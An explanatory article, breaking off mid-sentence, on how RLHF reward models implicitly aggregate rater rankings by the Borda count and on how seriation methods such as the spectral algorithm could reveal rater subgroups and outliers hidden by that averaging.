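# Finding rater subgroups and outliers by seriation when a reward model averages their rankings

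## Raters, rankings and reward models

A reward model is a trained program that takes a question and a chatbot's response and returns a single number as a score. Developers fit it to human judgments about which responses are better, then train the chatbot to produce responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. ChatGPT's release made it famous, and it is now one stage of a longer training process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, where a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The balance between human and AI feedback in the newest models is unknown.

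Suppose seven people rank the same four answers to a question about getting red wine out of a carpet. One answer is a single line, one is short, one is long and one is an essay. Four raters rank them by length, shortest first. Two rank them in the opposite order. The last rater puts the long answer first, then the single line, the essay and the short answer, for no apparent reason. Training needs one score per answer, so the seven rankings have to be combined into four scores.

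The usual way of producing the reward model's four numbers amounts to averaging over the raters, so the numbers don't show the two camps, their sizes, or the occasional rater who belongs to neither. A statistical technique called seriation might recover that information from the feedback data. It arranges objects along a line so that similar ones lie close together. Issartel, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Minimax optimal seriation in polynomial time*, trace the problem to archaeologists putting graves in date order. An order and its reverse count as the same solution because the line has no built-in direction (*Active Seriation*, 2026).

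### From rankings to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained a language model to imitate answers that people had written. It then sampled four to nine responses to each prompt and asked a contractor to rank them. About 40 contractors did this work, and the reward model's dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

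OpenAI trained the reward model on pairs of responses taken from each ranking. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single batch, because the model overfitted when the engineers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. Other developers skip the ranking and show raters two responses at a time. Often the rater marks a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these answers to a win or loss before training.

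To turn wins and losses into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the chance that a rater prefers a to b is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, concludes that comparisons can never determine an absolute level of reward. OpenAI set the level by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

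Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each recorded choice. The loss for a comparison is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the winner's score is two points higher, and 2.13 when it is two points lower. The scores come from a neural network, usually a language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. This lets a reward model score responses that no rater has seen.

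The wine-stain case is small enough to fit without a network, giving each answer its own free score. Seven rankings of four answers yield 42 comparisons, and the best-fitting scores are these:

| Answer | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| Single line | 0.53 |
| Long | 0.07 |
| Short | −0.07 |
| Essay | −0.53 |

None of the seven raters submitted that order. Four of the seven (57%) prefer the short answer to the long one, but the fitted scores put the long answer ahead and imply that only 46% prefer the short one. The odd rater caused this by ranking the long answer first and the short one last. Without that rater, the short answer returns to second place and the scores reproduce the four-person majority's order exactly. Neither fit shows that two raters preferred the reverse of the majority's order.

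The last stage trains the language model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised solution in which training multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its score times a strength setting, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The score gap that one eccentric ranking created between the long and the short answer is only about 0.15, but it shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.16 at strength 1 and by a factor of more than four at strength 10.

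The reward model in this pipeline never receives the rater's name. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity a case of "hidden context" because it affects the feedback but is not an input to the model that learns from it. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who needed the grant. Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption behind the pooling, which is that raters are interchangeable and their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared truth. This has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

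### The Borda score

A method of counting votes named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda describes the averaging more exactly. The Borda score that a rater gives an item is the number of items the rater places below it. With four items the favourite gets 3 and the last gets 0. The Borda scale is the average of these scores over all the raters, one number per item. Choulakian and Allard (2020), in *Uncovering and displaying the coherent groups of rank data*, illustrate both with four raters and three items:

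| Ranking, best first | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Borda scale** | **1.25** | **1.25** | **0.5** |

A and B tie, and C comes last.

A reward model is trained on comparisons between pairs, so it helps to express an item's place on the Borda scale in terms of pairs. The pairwise share of one item over another is the fraction of raters who prefer it or, for a large population, the chance that a randomly drawn rater does. In the table, two of the four raters prefer A to B, a share of 0.5, and three of the four prefer A to C, a share of 0.75. These shares add up to 1.25, which is A's place on the Borda scale. The same sum is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 for B and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for C.

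This always works. A rater's Borda score for an item is a count: one for each other item that the rater places below it. Averaging the count over raters gives the same total as averaging each one separately and then adding, so for n raters

$$\text{Borda scale}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{raters}}\;\sum_{b \neq a} [\,a \text{ above } b\,] = \sum_{b \neq a} \text{share}(a \text{ over } b)$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the rater places a above b and 0 otherwise. Some authors divide by the number of items, which turns the sum into an average chance of winning and leaves the order of the items as it was.

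Converting rankings to pairwise shares loses track of which choices came from the same person. Converting those shares to the Borda scale then merges all of an item's comparisons into one total, so the individual results are lost. For the wine-stain answers, the Borda scale is 2.00 for the single line, 1.57 for the long answer, 1.43 for the short one and 1.00 for the essay. The Bradley–Terry scores give the same order, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two orders always match under ideal conditions.

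### Subgroups, outliers and noise

The seven raters disagree, but "disagreement" covers several situations that call for different responses.

A subgroup is a set of raters whose orderings are the same or nearly the same. The four who like brevity are one subgroup, and the two who like length are another. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three more clearly defined subgroups of 20 raters each, one favouring concise responses, one detailed responses and one technical or formal ones. Even there, members kept to their group's preference only 80% or 85% of the time. Real raters can form subgroups without differing in values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If raters apply these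 two readings consistently, their rankings would split just as they would over a difference in values, but clearer instructions might be enough to fix the problem.

An outlier is a rater who fits no group, like the seventh rater in the example. Whether a rater counts as an outlier depends on which groups the analyst has already recognised. If the analyst looks for only one group among the seven, the two raters who prefer long answers become outliers too. The label matters in practice because developers have to decide which raters to keep. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists whether to remove raters who give too many unexpected responses as one of the design choices for a feedback pipeline.

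Noise is variation within one person, where the same rater would answer differently on another day. The only direct way to see it is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of responses with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, though the latter rests on only 29 comparisons. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, which ought to be one of the most favourable settings for stable preferences.

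OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is hard to interpret beside this figure. The tasks were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the remaining 27% could come mostly from stable differences in taste or mostly from mood and attention. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) makes this distinction precise. It assigns each rater a personal average, the answer they would tend towards over many repetitions of the same question. Persistent disagreement is the variance of these averages across raters, and noise is the scatter of a single rater's answers around their own average. A subgroup requires persistent disagreement, but noise can produce a ranking that looks like an outlier's. With only one ranking from the seventh rater, we can't tell whether that person holds an unusual view or was answering carelessly.

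Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether noise cancels out in the average by removing the most inconsistent raters from two feedback datasets. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Some of the shift may have a different cause, since the filter could also remove people who hold an uncommon view and express it less steadily. Lambert's open questions about preference data include whether developers should treat disagreement among raters as noise or as a signal.

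### Two literatures with one score in common

The tools for separating these cases come from rank-data statistics, the study of ballots, surveys and taste tests in which many people order a few items. The field has had little to do with chatbots. Choulakian and Allard's method splits the items into two blocks, a form of seriation, and uses the split to sort the raters into coherent groups plus a leftover "noisy group" of outliers. Despite the name, the members of this group are outliers in the sense used here and may be entirely steady in their views. The proof that reward models follow the Borda order comes from the theory of learning from human preferences, in work on how pooling affects the resulting model.

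Both lines of work are based on the Borda score, but the statisticians start from a table with one row for every rater, and reward-model training discards those rows. Searches in early December 2026 found no study that applies seriation, or Choulakian and Allard's method, to the data behind a reward model. Neither the simulation with three groups of artificial raters nor *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) appears to use seriation. *Multiple latent orderings* does take a similar approach, fitting up to five hidden orderings to a single set of comparisons. Its "raters" are language models ranking 50 American cities by population. Roughly one ordering was enough to fit the comparisons from Gemma 4 31B, while those from Qwen 2.5 14B required about four.

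## How a reward model combines raters into a Borda ordering

The fitted scores ranked the wine-stain answers in the same order as the Borda scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two orders must match under ideal conditions.

### The theorem and its proof

The conditions are demanding. Raters must compare every pair of items equally often, with enough data that the recorded fraction of wins for each pair equals the pairwise share. The score function must be unrestricted, so that every item has its own free score, whereas a neural network scores all items with the same parameters. The loss must also include a regulariser, a small penalty on large scores. Without it, an item that every rater puts first has no best score, because raising its score always improves the fit a little.

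Raters don't have to behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The shares can come from any mixture of raters, including raters who contradict one another.

For the proof, write u(a) for the score of item a, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the function that turns a score difference into a predicted chance of winning. If s(a,b) is the share of raters who prefer a to b, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_{a \neq b} s(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a u(a)^2$$

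where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each score is zero. For a single pair, the derivative with respect to u(a) works out to σ(u(a) − u(b)) − s(a,b), the predicted chance minus the actual share. Adding up the pairs that involve a, and including the penalty, gives

$$\lambda u(a) + \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} s(a,b) = \text{Borda scale}(a)$$

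When the penalty is tiny, the first term hardly matters, and each item's predicted total of wins has to equal its actual total. The individual predictions can still be wrong. These are the figures for the single-line answer about the wine stain:

| Single line against | Raters who prefer it | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 of 7 (0.71) | 0.65 |
| Long | 4 of 7 (0.57) | 0.61 |
| Essay | 5 of 7 (0.71) | 0.74 |
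| **Total** | **14 of 7 (2.00)** | **2.00** |

All three predictions miss, but the errors cancel.

It remains to compare two items. Add ½ to both sides of the equation. Since σ(0) = ½, this amounts to including each item's comparison with itself, and the left side then has the same form for every item:

$$\text{Borda scale}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2} = h(u(a)), \qquad h(t) = \lambda t + \sum_{\text{all } c} \sigma\big(t-u(c)\big)$$

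If a stands higher than b on the Borda scale, then h(u(a)) is larger than h(u(b)). Because h(t) always increases with t, u(a) must also be larger than u(b). This short version of the argument follows Halpern and colleagues, who trace the equation for total wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry, among others, rediscovered the equation, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to reward models whose raters are hidden.

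They also checked this in a simulation where the items were points between 0 and 1. Every rater valued items below 0.8 at their position. Above 0.8, half the raters valued an item at twice its position and the other half valued it at zero. Average utility therefore equalled an item's position throughout, but the Borda scale fell by about half at 0.8 because half the raters ranked the items above that point last. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scale.

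### When the order matches average utility

Many people would want a reward model to rank responses by average utility, which is how much each response is worth to raters on average. If raters could report utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover these averages, but comparisons between responses give a weaker guarantee.

A rater's utility for an item is the item's average utility across raters plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if the deviations are independent from item to item and all come from the same distribution. The proof also requires that small differences between deviations be possible, as they are with normal and uniform distributions. Under these conditions, the items' utility distributions differ only in their averages, so an item with a higher average is more likely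 to be preferred over any given rival than an item with a lower average is.

Careless mistakes might look roughly like this, but differences between subgroups don't. Someone who likes the single-line answer more than most people do will probably also like the short answer more than most, so their deviations are correlated. The Borda order may still agree with average utility, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

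Borda count and average utility disagree in the example of the college-admissions chatbot. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of its users are well off. Suppose that reading about the grant for low-income students lowers utility by 1 unit for each of these users and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but the response that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons and so gets the lower score. The comparisons would be the same if the benefit were 2,000 units instead of 20.

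The trouble can arise even when a majority prefers the option with the higher average, as an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows. Answer A has a value of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a value of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the other 10%, who all get 0 from A. Answer C has a value of 2 for everyone.

| Answer | Average utility | Pairwise shares | Borda scale |
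|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.6 over B, 0.6 over C | 1.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.4 over A, 0.9 over C | 1.3 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.4 over A, 0.1 over B | 0.5 |

A has the highest average utility and a majority over each rival, but B comes first on the Borda scale because it beats C by a much wider margin than A does. No algorithm can always identify the item with the higher average utility from comparisons alone, because they don't contain enough information.

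An identity in the same paper shows what Borda averages in place of utility. For each rater, take the fraction of items that the rater values less than item a, and add half the fraction that the rater values exactly as much, counting a itself. Call this the rater's utility percentile for a, or F_r(u_r(a)). With m items,

$$\frac{\text{Borda scale}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}}{m} = \text{average over raters of } F_r(u_r(a))$$

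In the table above, 60% of raters rank A first of three answers, a percentile of 0.83, and 40% rank it last, a percentile of 0.17. The average is 0.57, which equals (1.2 + 0.5)/3, where 1.2 is the average number of answers ranked below A. A rater who values A at 10 and a rater who values it at 1,000 both contribute 0.83 if they rank it first.

If a rater's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the percentile is an S-shaped function of utility, steep in the middle and flatter at both ends. Very good and very bad responses therefore count for less than they would in an average of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this hurts the students who needed the grant, but it can also be protective, because giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

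### The same rule without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that the Borda result also holds for DPO. With unlimited data, the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before training follows the Borda order. The top response gets the largest proportional increase, though it may remain rare if the original model hardly ever produced it.

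Their examples use noisy raters, with each type following a Bradley–Terry model with its own utilities. They report Borda scores as an average chance of winning and count a response's comparison with itself as half a win.

In one example, two types of rater are equally common. Type A values the first response at 6 and the second at 1, while type B values them at 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average utility, 5 against 4.5, and wins 50.2% of direct comparisons with the first. Adding a third response that both types value at 2 reverses their Borda order, even though neither type has changed how it values the first two. The first response beats the third 86% of the time, but the second beats it only 63% of the time, so the Borda scores become about 0.62 for the first response and 0.55 for the second.

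In the other example, all raters value the first response at 0.5. The second is worth 1 to 90% of them, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. The first response has the higher average utility, 0.5 against −0.1, but the second has the higher Borda score, about 0.53 against 0.47, so DPO favours the second.

The noise in the raters' choices carries some information about strength of feeling here. The mild majority picks the second response only 62% of the time and the offended minority rejects it almost every time, so the second response's overall share is 56%. It would be 90% if the raters never made random choices. But stronger feelings in the minority can barely lower the share further, because the minority already rejects the response almost every time. Replacing −10 with −1,000 would leave the share at 56%.

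### Uneven sampling, limited data and shared parameters

Real feedback data break all the theorem's conditions to some degree. The theorem still holds under uneven sampling if the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, as when developers sample both from one language model. Halpern and colleagues prove this. The only change is that the Borda average weights each opponent by how often it appears.

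The order therefore depends on what the language model happened to write. In a variant of the example with two types of rater, Shirali and colleagues gave the third response a utility of 4 and varied how often it appeared. Raising its frequency from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. The problem persists even with infinitely many comparisons, so more data would not solve it.

To see how often this might happen in real data, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much various groups of respondents favoured each answer option, and computed Borda orders under different sampling frequencies. The order could change for 306 questions, about 20%, and stayed the same for the rest however unevenly the options appeared. The top choice could change for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others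 was enough to change the order. These figures depend on utilities estimated with a model of how people choose, and survey options aren't chatbot responses.

The problem is worse when raters never compare some pairs. Suppose four responses have true scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare only neighbours. The response with a score of 2 loses to the one above it 73% of the time and beats the one below it 73% of the time, so it wins half its comparisons, as does the response with a score of 1. A count of wins therefore ties them, while a Bradley–Terry fit accounts for the strength of each opponent and recovers the one-point gap. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes more generally that the two rankings can differ on an incomplete set of pairs even if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

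When raters don't follow the model, the pairs compared most often dominate the fit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that training minimises the average mismatch between the actual and predicted shares of comparisons each response wins, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, constructed a case in which this weighting misranks two responses, A and B. Nearly all comparisons involve a third, popular response, C. Most raters like C best and see a little value in A, while a tiny minority likes only B. Because of that minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A, although A has a far higher average utility.

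This would be harmless if training moved the language model to C. But if the model almost never writes C, the penalty for moving away from its starting point can prevent it from getting there. Training then shifts the model from A to B.

Limited data cause more ordinary errors. In the example with the offended minority, the majority's response has a true share of 56%, but it would win fewer than half of 100 independent comparisons about one time in ten. With many items, both the number and the pattern of comparisons matter. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) reviews results on when the fit recovers every item's score. If pairs are random, the number of opponents each item needs to meet grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Designs in which some items appear far more often than others are harder to analyse.

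OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT came close to meeting one of the theorem's conditions, because using all the pairs from a ranking means that every pair for that prompt appears equally often. It fell far short of another, because a single contractor's ranking leaves no other raters to average over for that prompt. Any averaging over raters has to happen across prompts, through the parameters that the network uses for all of them.

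The reward model therefore averages together judgments from raters whose prompts look alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this in a public dataset where some raters judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most harmlessness comparisons used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompt indicated the criterion. Models trained on the combined data applied the matching criterion to each kind of prompt instead of blending the two. To study the blend, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the comparisons using the opposite criterion. Similarly, a subgroup of raters who mostly judged responses to coding questions could shape the scores for those questions with little effect elsewhere.

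Borda guarantees that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Shared parameters can also break this guarantee. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that it can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and if most comparisons are better fit by different weights, the model can give the unanimously preferred response the lower score. Later work extended the result to richer kinds of model.

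A bigger network can fix errors of this kind, but it can't make a single score reproduce every set of pairwise shares. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that converts each share to log-odds, the logarithm of the share divided by one minus the share. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a over b, b over c and c over a must add up to zero, because they are score differences around a loop. In the wine-stain rankings, the log-odds of single line over short, short over long and long over single line add up to about 0.92. The Borda theorem still holds because it doesn't assume that the model is correct, but no network of any size could predict all those shares.

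Developers often collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict, which changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. A reward model trained on those verdicts ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. For the wine-stain answers, this gives single line, short, long, essay, the same order as the four raters who like brevity. In the three-answer example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, it puts A first, as average utility does.

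It's hard to measure how far a real reward model departs from average utility, because raters' utilities can't be observed. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated them. They relabelled a feedback dataset as if three types of rater had judged it, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium, and then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the anonymous labels. The reward model agreed with the average utility of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. DPO agreed on only 67.4%, but both methods follow Borda in theory, so most of DPO's shortfall probably has a cause other than the Borda ordering. This suggests that the Borda order and average utility usually agree, at least when raters disagree about length.

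### Is Borda a good rule?

There is a respectable case for the Borda ordering. It counts wins, which is the normal way to rank competitors in a balanced sports tournament, where everyone plays everyone else, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that Ariel Rubinstein derived the practice from axioms in 1980. The alternatives are also limited when only pairwise shares are available. Many voting methods award points by rank, such as one point for first place and nothing otherwise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda, which has equal steps between ranks, is the only one of these methods that can be computed from pairwise shares. The Copeland rule can also be computed from them, but it doesn't award points by rank.

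Borda also has a limited worst case if raters are noisy. Gölz and colleagues put each rater's utilities between 0 and 1 and use a number β for how decisively raters choose. They then ask how many times higher the best possible average utility could be than that of the Borda winner. The ratio is never more than

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

The same expression without the square is a lower bound on any method's worst-case loss when each rater gives only one comparison. At β = 1, where a rater picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 only 73% of the time, the limit for Borda is 1.17 and the lower bound is 1.08. At β = 5, where the rater picks the better response 99% of the time, the limit is 6.4 and the lower bound is 2.5. So Borda is nearly as good as possible for hesitant raters and may be much worse for decisive ones. These bounds assume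 that training can move the model all the way to the winner. When the penalty for straying from the original model prevents this, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β.

Supporters also like Borda because it tends to pick compromises. A response that most people find acceptable can beat one with passionate supporters and equally passionate opponents. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic complaint about Borda is that this tendency favors bland responses over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate it with three types of rater judging summaries. One type values long summaries at 4 and short ones at 0, another values short ones at 4 and long ones at 0, and the third values both at 0. All three value a medium summary at 1. Borda ranks the medium summary first, although its average utility of 1 is lower than the 1.33 of either extreme.

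However, a Borda ordering doesn't always favor bland responses. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks policies by their performance in trials, compares a policy that scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest with one that reliably scores 0.85. The first policy wins 70% of their contests, so Bradley–Terry methods rank it higher despite its lower average. With raters in place of trials, a response that 70% of people slightly prefer can beat a solid one even if it's useless to everyone else.

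Near-duplicates are a more practical worry, since language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. In the example with answers A, B and C, B leads A by 1.3 to 1.2. If the dataset also contains two paraphrases of B, and raters choose at random between B and either paraphrase, B beats each one 50% of the time. A beats each one 60% of the time, so A now leads B by 2.4 to 2.3. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It works, but it requires choosing a measure of closeness.

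Reward-model developers rarely choose Borda on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that training methods apply it even when the designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Raters may not know about it either, but those who do can exploit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, A's supporters honestly rank B second and C last. If slightly more than a sixth of them swapped B and C, B's score would fall below 1.2 and A would win. Contractors with no stake in the outcome have little reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a chatbot they rely on might.

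## Ordering raters along a line by how much they disagree

Seriation can take the raters' rankings before the reward model averages them and place the raters along a line, with those who rank alike next to each other. Any subgroups should appear as stretches of the line where raters are close together.

### Kendall distance and the Robinson condition

The usual measure of disagreement between two rankings is the Kendall distance, the number of item pairs that the two raters put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a distance of zero. Four items form six pairs, so a ranking of four items and its reverse have a distance of six. Both raters need to have ranked the same items, so the distance can't be computed from data with one rater per prompt, like InstructGPT's.

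Suppose rater 1 ranks four items ABCD, rater 2 ABDC, rater 3 DCAB and rater 4 DCBA. Raters 1 and 2 disagree only on the order of C and D, so their distance is 1. Raters 1 and 3 agree on only one of the six pairs, A and B, so their distance is 5.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 (ABCD)** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Rater 2 (ABDC)** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Rater 3 (DCAB)** | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
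| **Rater 4 (DCBA)** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the numbers grow with distance from the diagonal. This is the Robinson condition, which takes its name from the statistician W. S. Robinson, who wrote about archaeological dating in 1951. Formally, if raters i, k and j stand in that order, then

$$d(i,j) \ge d(i,k) \quad\text{and}\quad d(i,j) \ge d(k,j)$$

so the two outer raters of any three are at least as far apart as any other two. Many authors state the condition for similarities, which shrink away from the diagonal, and call the version for distances "anti-Robinson".

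The table also has two obvious blocks. Raters 1 and 2 are a distance of 1 apart, as are raters 3 and 4, but any rater in one pair is at least 4 from any rater in the other.

These four rankings also have a stronger property called "single-crossing", which means that as we move along the line, no pair swaps back after it has swapped. *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles* (2018) traces the idea to work in the 1970s on voting over income tax. Here, C and D swap between raters 1 and 2, four pairs swap between raters 2 and 3, and A and B swap between raters 3 and 4, so the distance between raters 1 and 4 is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) uses the fact that the distance from the leftmost voter increases along the line, so once we know which rater is at one end, sorting by distance from that rater gives the order.

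Single-crossing rankings don't have to form blocks. In a four-voter example from *Map of Elections* (2024), one pair of candidates swaps order between the first and second voters, three pairs swap between the second and third, and two between the third and fourth. The voters fit perfectly on a line, but it's much less clear where to divide them into groups.

### A rater who fits nowhere

Now add rater 5, who ranks the items BDAC. This rater's distances from raters 1 to 4 are 3, 2, 4 and 3.

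We can look for rater 5's place in the order by comparing three raters at a time. The two who disagree most must have the third between them. *Active Seriation* uses the same test, with noisy similarities, to insert objects into an order one by one. For the first four raters, the test allows only the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or its reverse. Among raters 1, 4 and 5, raters 1 and 4 disagree most, so rater 5 must be between them. But among raters 3, 4 and 5, raters 3 and 5 disagree most, so rater 4 must be between them. That would put rater 5 beyond rater 4, so no position for rater 5 satisfies both requirements.

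Some positions are still better than others. Five raters form ten sets of three, and each set has two inequalities to satisfy, which makes 20 checks. *An Experimental Comparison of Seriation Methods For One-Mode Two-Way Data* (Hahsler, 2017) reviews scoring methods that include counting the failed checks.

| Position of rater 5 | Failed checks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Before rater 1 | 5 |
| Between raters 1 and 2 | 4 |
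| Between raters 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Between raters 3 and 4 | 6 |
| After rater 4 | 7 |

Rater 5 has an unusual ranking that happened to land in the middle. The middle position fails only once, which looks like a good fit, and someone who saw only the final order would probably take rater 5 for a moderate. But a real moderate might rank the items ADBC, which is 1 away from rater 2's ranking and 3 away from rater 3's. Those distances add up to 4, the same as the distance between raters 2 and 3. Rater 5's distances from the same two raters add up to 6, and rater 5 is the only one of the five who puts B first.

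### The spectral algorithm

Five raters have only 60 possible orders, counting an order and its reverse as one, so a computer can try them all. The number of orders grows so fast that trying them all soon becomes impractical. *Getting Things in Order*, by Hahsler, Hornik and Buchta, puts the practical limit for more efficient exact searches at around 40 objects. A popular choice for larger sets is the spectral algorithm. *A Spectral Algorithm for Seriation and the Consecutive Ones Problem*, by Atkins, Boman and Hendrickson (1998), proved it correct for data without noise.

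It begins by turning distances into similarities. With four items we can subtract each distance from 6, so raters 1 and 2 have a similarity of 5 and raters 1 and 4 have a similarity of 0. The next step is to build a matrix called the Laplacian, which has each rater's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the individual similarities, with minus signs, everywhere else. For the first four raters it is

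$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -5 & -1 & 0\\ -5 & 8 & -2 & -1\\ -1 & -2 & 8 & -5\\ 0 & -1 & -5 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of a Laplacian is always zero, and its eigenvector gives every rater the same number, so it cannot order them. The eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, is −0.60, −0.37, 0.37 and 0.60 here. Sorting the raters by these numbers gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

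The reason this works is that the Fiedler vector minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} \text{similarity}(i,j)\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

among all lists of numbers that add up to zero and whose squares add up to one. Giving similar raters very different numbers is expensive, so they end up close together. Requiring the numbers to be the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on would make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Allowing any numbers turns it into a routine calculation.

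Atkins and colleagues proved that if some order satisfies the Robinson condition exactly, sorting the entries of the Fiedler vector finds it. Their proof starts with the raters in the right order and examines the differences between neighbouring entries. These differences form an eigenvector of another matrix, and the Robinson condition ensures that this matrix has such an eigenvector in which no two differences have opposite signs. The entries of the Fiedler vector therefore never switch between rising and falling along the line. Ties between entries, and cases where several eigenvectors share the second-smallest eigenvalue, need extra steps.

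With rater 5 included, no order satisfies the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply. The algorithm still returns an order. The entries for raters 1 to 5 are −0.59, −0.34, 0.42, 0.59 and −0.09, so rater 5 goes between raters 2 and 3, the position with one failed check.

### What is known about noisy data

Real similarities are noisy, which weakens the guarantees. Natik and Smith (2021), in *Consistency of Spectral Seriation*, studied random networks in which objects closer together on a hidden line are more likely to be linked. They proved that when the chance of a link depends only on that distance, the average error in the spectral order becomes a negligible fraction of the line as the number of objects grows. An added clean-up step also controls the largest error, but recovering the exact order is usually impossible.

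The assumption that only distance matters is important. Issartel and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the spectral method does badly without it, and they give a different algorithm that works more generally. Its largest error, as a fraction of the line, is at most proportional to

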